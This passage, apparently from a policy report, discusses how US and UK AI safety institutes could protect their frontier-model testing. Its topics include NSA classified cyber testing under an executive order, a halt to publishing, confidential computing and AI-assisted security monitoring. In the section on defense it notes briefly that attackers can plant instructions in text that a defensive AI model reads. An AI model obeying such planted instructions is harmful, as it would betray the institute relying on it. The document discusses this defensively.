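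| Treasury and CISA | Develop the tests and the program together with the NSA |
| Commerce, through NIST's director | One of several officials whom the three must consult |
| The US center | None by name |

The NSA director must consult several officials, none of them from Commerce, before deciding which models are covered. Labs that join the program can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access comes with requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, but the order provides no money for meeting them. An agency that could not meet them would presumably have to leave the testing to one that could.

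It also requires the Treasury, with help from the NSA and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates the release of patches. An institute that found flaws while testing a model could pass them on immediately instead of keeping a list.

The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the order leaves open who should test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. That testing is some of the center's most sensitive work.

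### What security agencies can and cannot protect

The NSA can provide protected rooms, computers and round-the-clock monitoring that the US center could never afford. Tens of thousands of people work at the agency's headquarters compound in Maryland. It is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the leading models, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. That claim is too strong, since the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a tiny fraction of the NSA's staff.

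The center can use some of this without moving. Digital Policy Alert reported that the center's May 2026 agreements support classified testing, and that evaluators from the interagency task force it chairs can also take part. This gives the center more testers but also gives more people access to each secret.

Sharing a secret with a well-defended agency makes it safer only if the institute gives up its own copy. An earlier example assumed that a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing a secret from a lab and a 20% chance of stealing it from an institute, or 24% overall. Suppose an agency with a 3% risk also gets the secret. If the institute keeps its copy, the chance of a theft rises slightly:

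1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.97) = 26%

If the institute does the work on the agency's machines and takes nothing away, the chance falls to about 8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.97). The percentages are invented, but they show why occasionally using a classified room would not help much if staff then wrote up the results on their ordinary laptops.

Security agencies have serious failures too. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of NSA files in 2013, and three years later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Criminals and foreign governments later used some of those tools in attacks around the world. The NSA also attracts more capable spies than a small civilian center does, so test results moved there would have better defenses but face a greater threat.

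Classified work also creates practical problems. Many engineers at the labs have no clearance, so they could not read a classified report on faults in their own model. Under the executive order, the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to tell the people fixing the model.

UK AISI's ties to security agencies are closer than the US center's but less formal. Its previous director came from GCHQ and went back there. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, runs a joint research program with the institute on protecting AI computing. The public description covers research and trials of new technology but doesn't mention NCSC analysts monitoring the institute's own network. They may do so, but the published evidence for borrowed protection in Britain is mostly about advice and people.

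### The halt to publishing

The reported instruction to stop publishing came a week after the order. According to Hsiao, it intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models. By November, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether, although its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out after the June reports. Members of Congress raised the halt with the administration in June and again in August.

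Critics quoted by the news agency worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders could no longer tell if it did, because they cannot compare the center's results with their own or find errors in its methods. Keeping the work from outsiders harms testing even when nobody interferes, because other researchers cannot learn from it.

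Halting publication also makes security harder. Nobody can steal a result that the center has already published, so publishing is one of the few ways to hold less without losing access. The center has good reasons to keep some results secret, particularly methods of defeating safeguards. But a general rule against publishing means staff must guard harmless findings too, which gives them less reason to take each secret seriously.

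In a letter to two White House officials, Republican Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's cybersecurity skills and asked the administration to let the agency and the center work together, with the center publishing its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd valued the center's public reports on weaknesses in Chinese models, which help American companies decide what to avoid.

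The wider testing program has become less open since then. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to release key framework documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Axios article reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime.

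The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes Trump, warned in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such secrecy would let a president approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without explaining why. It described this as a possibility, and accepted that restricting Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. Secrecy has also had some benefits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and the US center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and Axios reported that the secret held for months. That is some evidence that a small center can keep an important secret, at least when a large agency is handling the same case.

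Britain could lose access to models as a result. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order would give the US government an exclusive look at covered models before any other trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the unpublished framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI will no longer be able to test some of the most important models before release, and will have fewer American secrets to protect only for that reason.

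### Secure computing

Better hardware could let an institute run a closed model without being trusted with its weights. The main technique is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted or sealed off even while working on it. Before the lab sends the key that unlocks the weights, it checks a signed record from the hardware of all the software that has started up, a process called attestation. If someone has changed a program to copy the weights, the record does not match the approved software and the lab withholds the key.

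The method can also protect an institute's test questions. In principle, the lab loads its model into the sealed part of the machine, the institute loads its test, and neither can see what the other has loaded. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but not yet ready for reliable large-scale use. The tools have to handle large computations more efficiently, and current secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

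To speed up this work, the UK government asked companies and researchers for ideas in January 2026 through *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from the joint program of DSIT, UK AISI and the NCSC. Five of its eight research areas cover ways to control who can read or copy data: confidential computing, attestation, cryptography, controls on copying weights, and cross-domain systems, which allow only approved information to pass between networks of different sensitivity. Two cover monitoring, including monitoring of the very fast connections between AI chips, where an intruder could move data unnoticed. The last covers attackers who learn about a model from its answers.

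Institutes cannot use the program to buy protection now. Respondents had a month to send up to five pages, and the government stressed that it was not buying anything. It planned to use the answers to choose small technical trials. It also asked what such systems would cost, who would buy them, and how much could be added to existing computers instead of built in from the start, which suggests that officials did not yet know. One reply came from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group whose members have an interest in selling the technology.

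If the trials succeed, an institute would rely less on its own administrators and more on chip makers and cloud companies. It would have to trust that their hardware has no serious flaws. The call mentions "side channels", which are clues such as timing or power use that can reveal what a sealed chip is doing. The institute would still need ordinary security, because testers have to read the results on a screen outside the sealed machine.

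### Using AI for defense

AI tools are already a cheap way to find weaknesses. UK AISI's 2026 exercise against a copy of its own research platform uncovered a real flaw for less than £1,000 (about $1,330) in model fees. At that price, the US center could repeat the exercise every month for about $16,000 a year in fees. But if five people spent two weeks on each exercise, as in the earlier estimate, their time would cost about $800,000 a year, or 8% of the center's appropriation.

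AI could save more by sorting alerts. Suppose an institute's systems raise 10,000 alerts a year, of which 10 are real intrusions, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 2,500 hours, or about 1.5 full-time employees. If an AI tool passes on 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, analysts have to check only about 209, which takes 52 hours. But the tool misses one real intrusion a year, probably a subtle one. At an institute where hacking is part of the routine work, the tool might pass on 10% of the false alerts, which would raise the checking time to about 250 hours.

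There is little public evidence from 2026 on how reliably AI tools catch skilled intruders. Until there is more, an institute could use them for the simpler task of isolating a suspicious machine or cancelling a key at night, leaving the investigation until morning. A bank would hesitate to do this because a mistake could cut off its customers. A research institute would usually lose only a few hours of an experiment, although that matters more when it has less than a week with a model. Automatic shutoff would reduce the need for the night shift, the most expensive part of the full operation.

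This kind of defense makes an institute dependent on the labs. An institute that sends its logs to a commercial model shows that model's owner which rivals' models it is testing. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Attackers can also plant instructions in text that they know the model will read. Access can disappear for political reasons, too. The Commerce Department's export controls temporarily removed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public use in June 2026, so a foreign institute that relied on them could have suddenly lost part of its defenses.

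Under the June order, CISA must expand programs that provide AI-enabled defensive tools and help agencies get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. But later that month, many agencies wanted new AI tools and had no clear White House guidance on using them, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). A small center with little legal and procurement staff would find that uncertainty especially hard to handle.

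### An independent budget or an agency that already has one

One argument for giving the US center its own security budget is that it cannot hand over everything that needs protecting. Wherever the most sensitive tests take place, the center still has accounts with several labs, and its staff remember the results. A host agency with more important secrets will probably give these a low priority. A center with its own security team could also warn a lab of a theft immediately, without asking another agency for permission.

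Some outsiders want the civilian center to keep the main role. In June, OpenAI proposed making the center the government's premier institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The same package would also prevent states from making their own rules, which would serve OpenAI's interests. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the center and CISA already had the tools for voluntary testing. Others consider a voluntary system inadequate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for a formal body of the kind the order was meant to avoid. Such a body would probably receive more secrets than the center does now, so it would need a larger security budget.

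A simpler reason to move sensitive testing to the NSA is that the NSA has already paid for most of the protection. The center has money for at most 28 people and no permanent director, and it would need years to build something similar even if Congress gave it the funds tomorrow. Models that are good at hacking are improving much faster than that. Using a single well-defended site would also give thieves fewer places to target.

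The best choice depends on the kind of test. The NSA is well suited to cyber tests because it knows the subject and the results can reveal flaws in systems the government uses, but it has no comparable advantage in chemistry or biology. General measurements of what models can do are more useful if they are public, and they need less protection. The center could therefore do its most dangerous cyber testing on the NSA's premises, take no copies away, and do its other testing itself. It would need a few security specialists of its own and a written right to publish anything that is not classified. Without that right, a host agency could end up controlling what the center says about work done elsewhere.

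UK AISI has less reason to move. It can pay for the full operation with about 8% of its budget, and it already gets expertise from GCHQ and the NCSC. It would also lose more staff by moving than the US center would, because it hires researchers from abroad and Britain's highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence.
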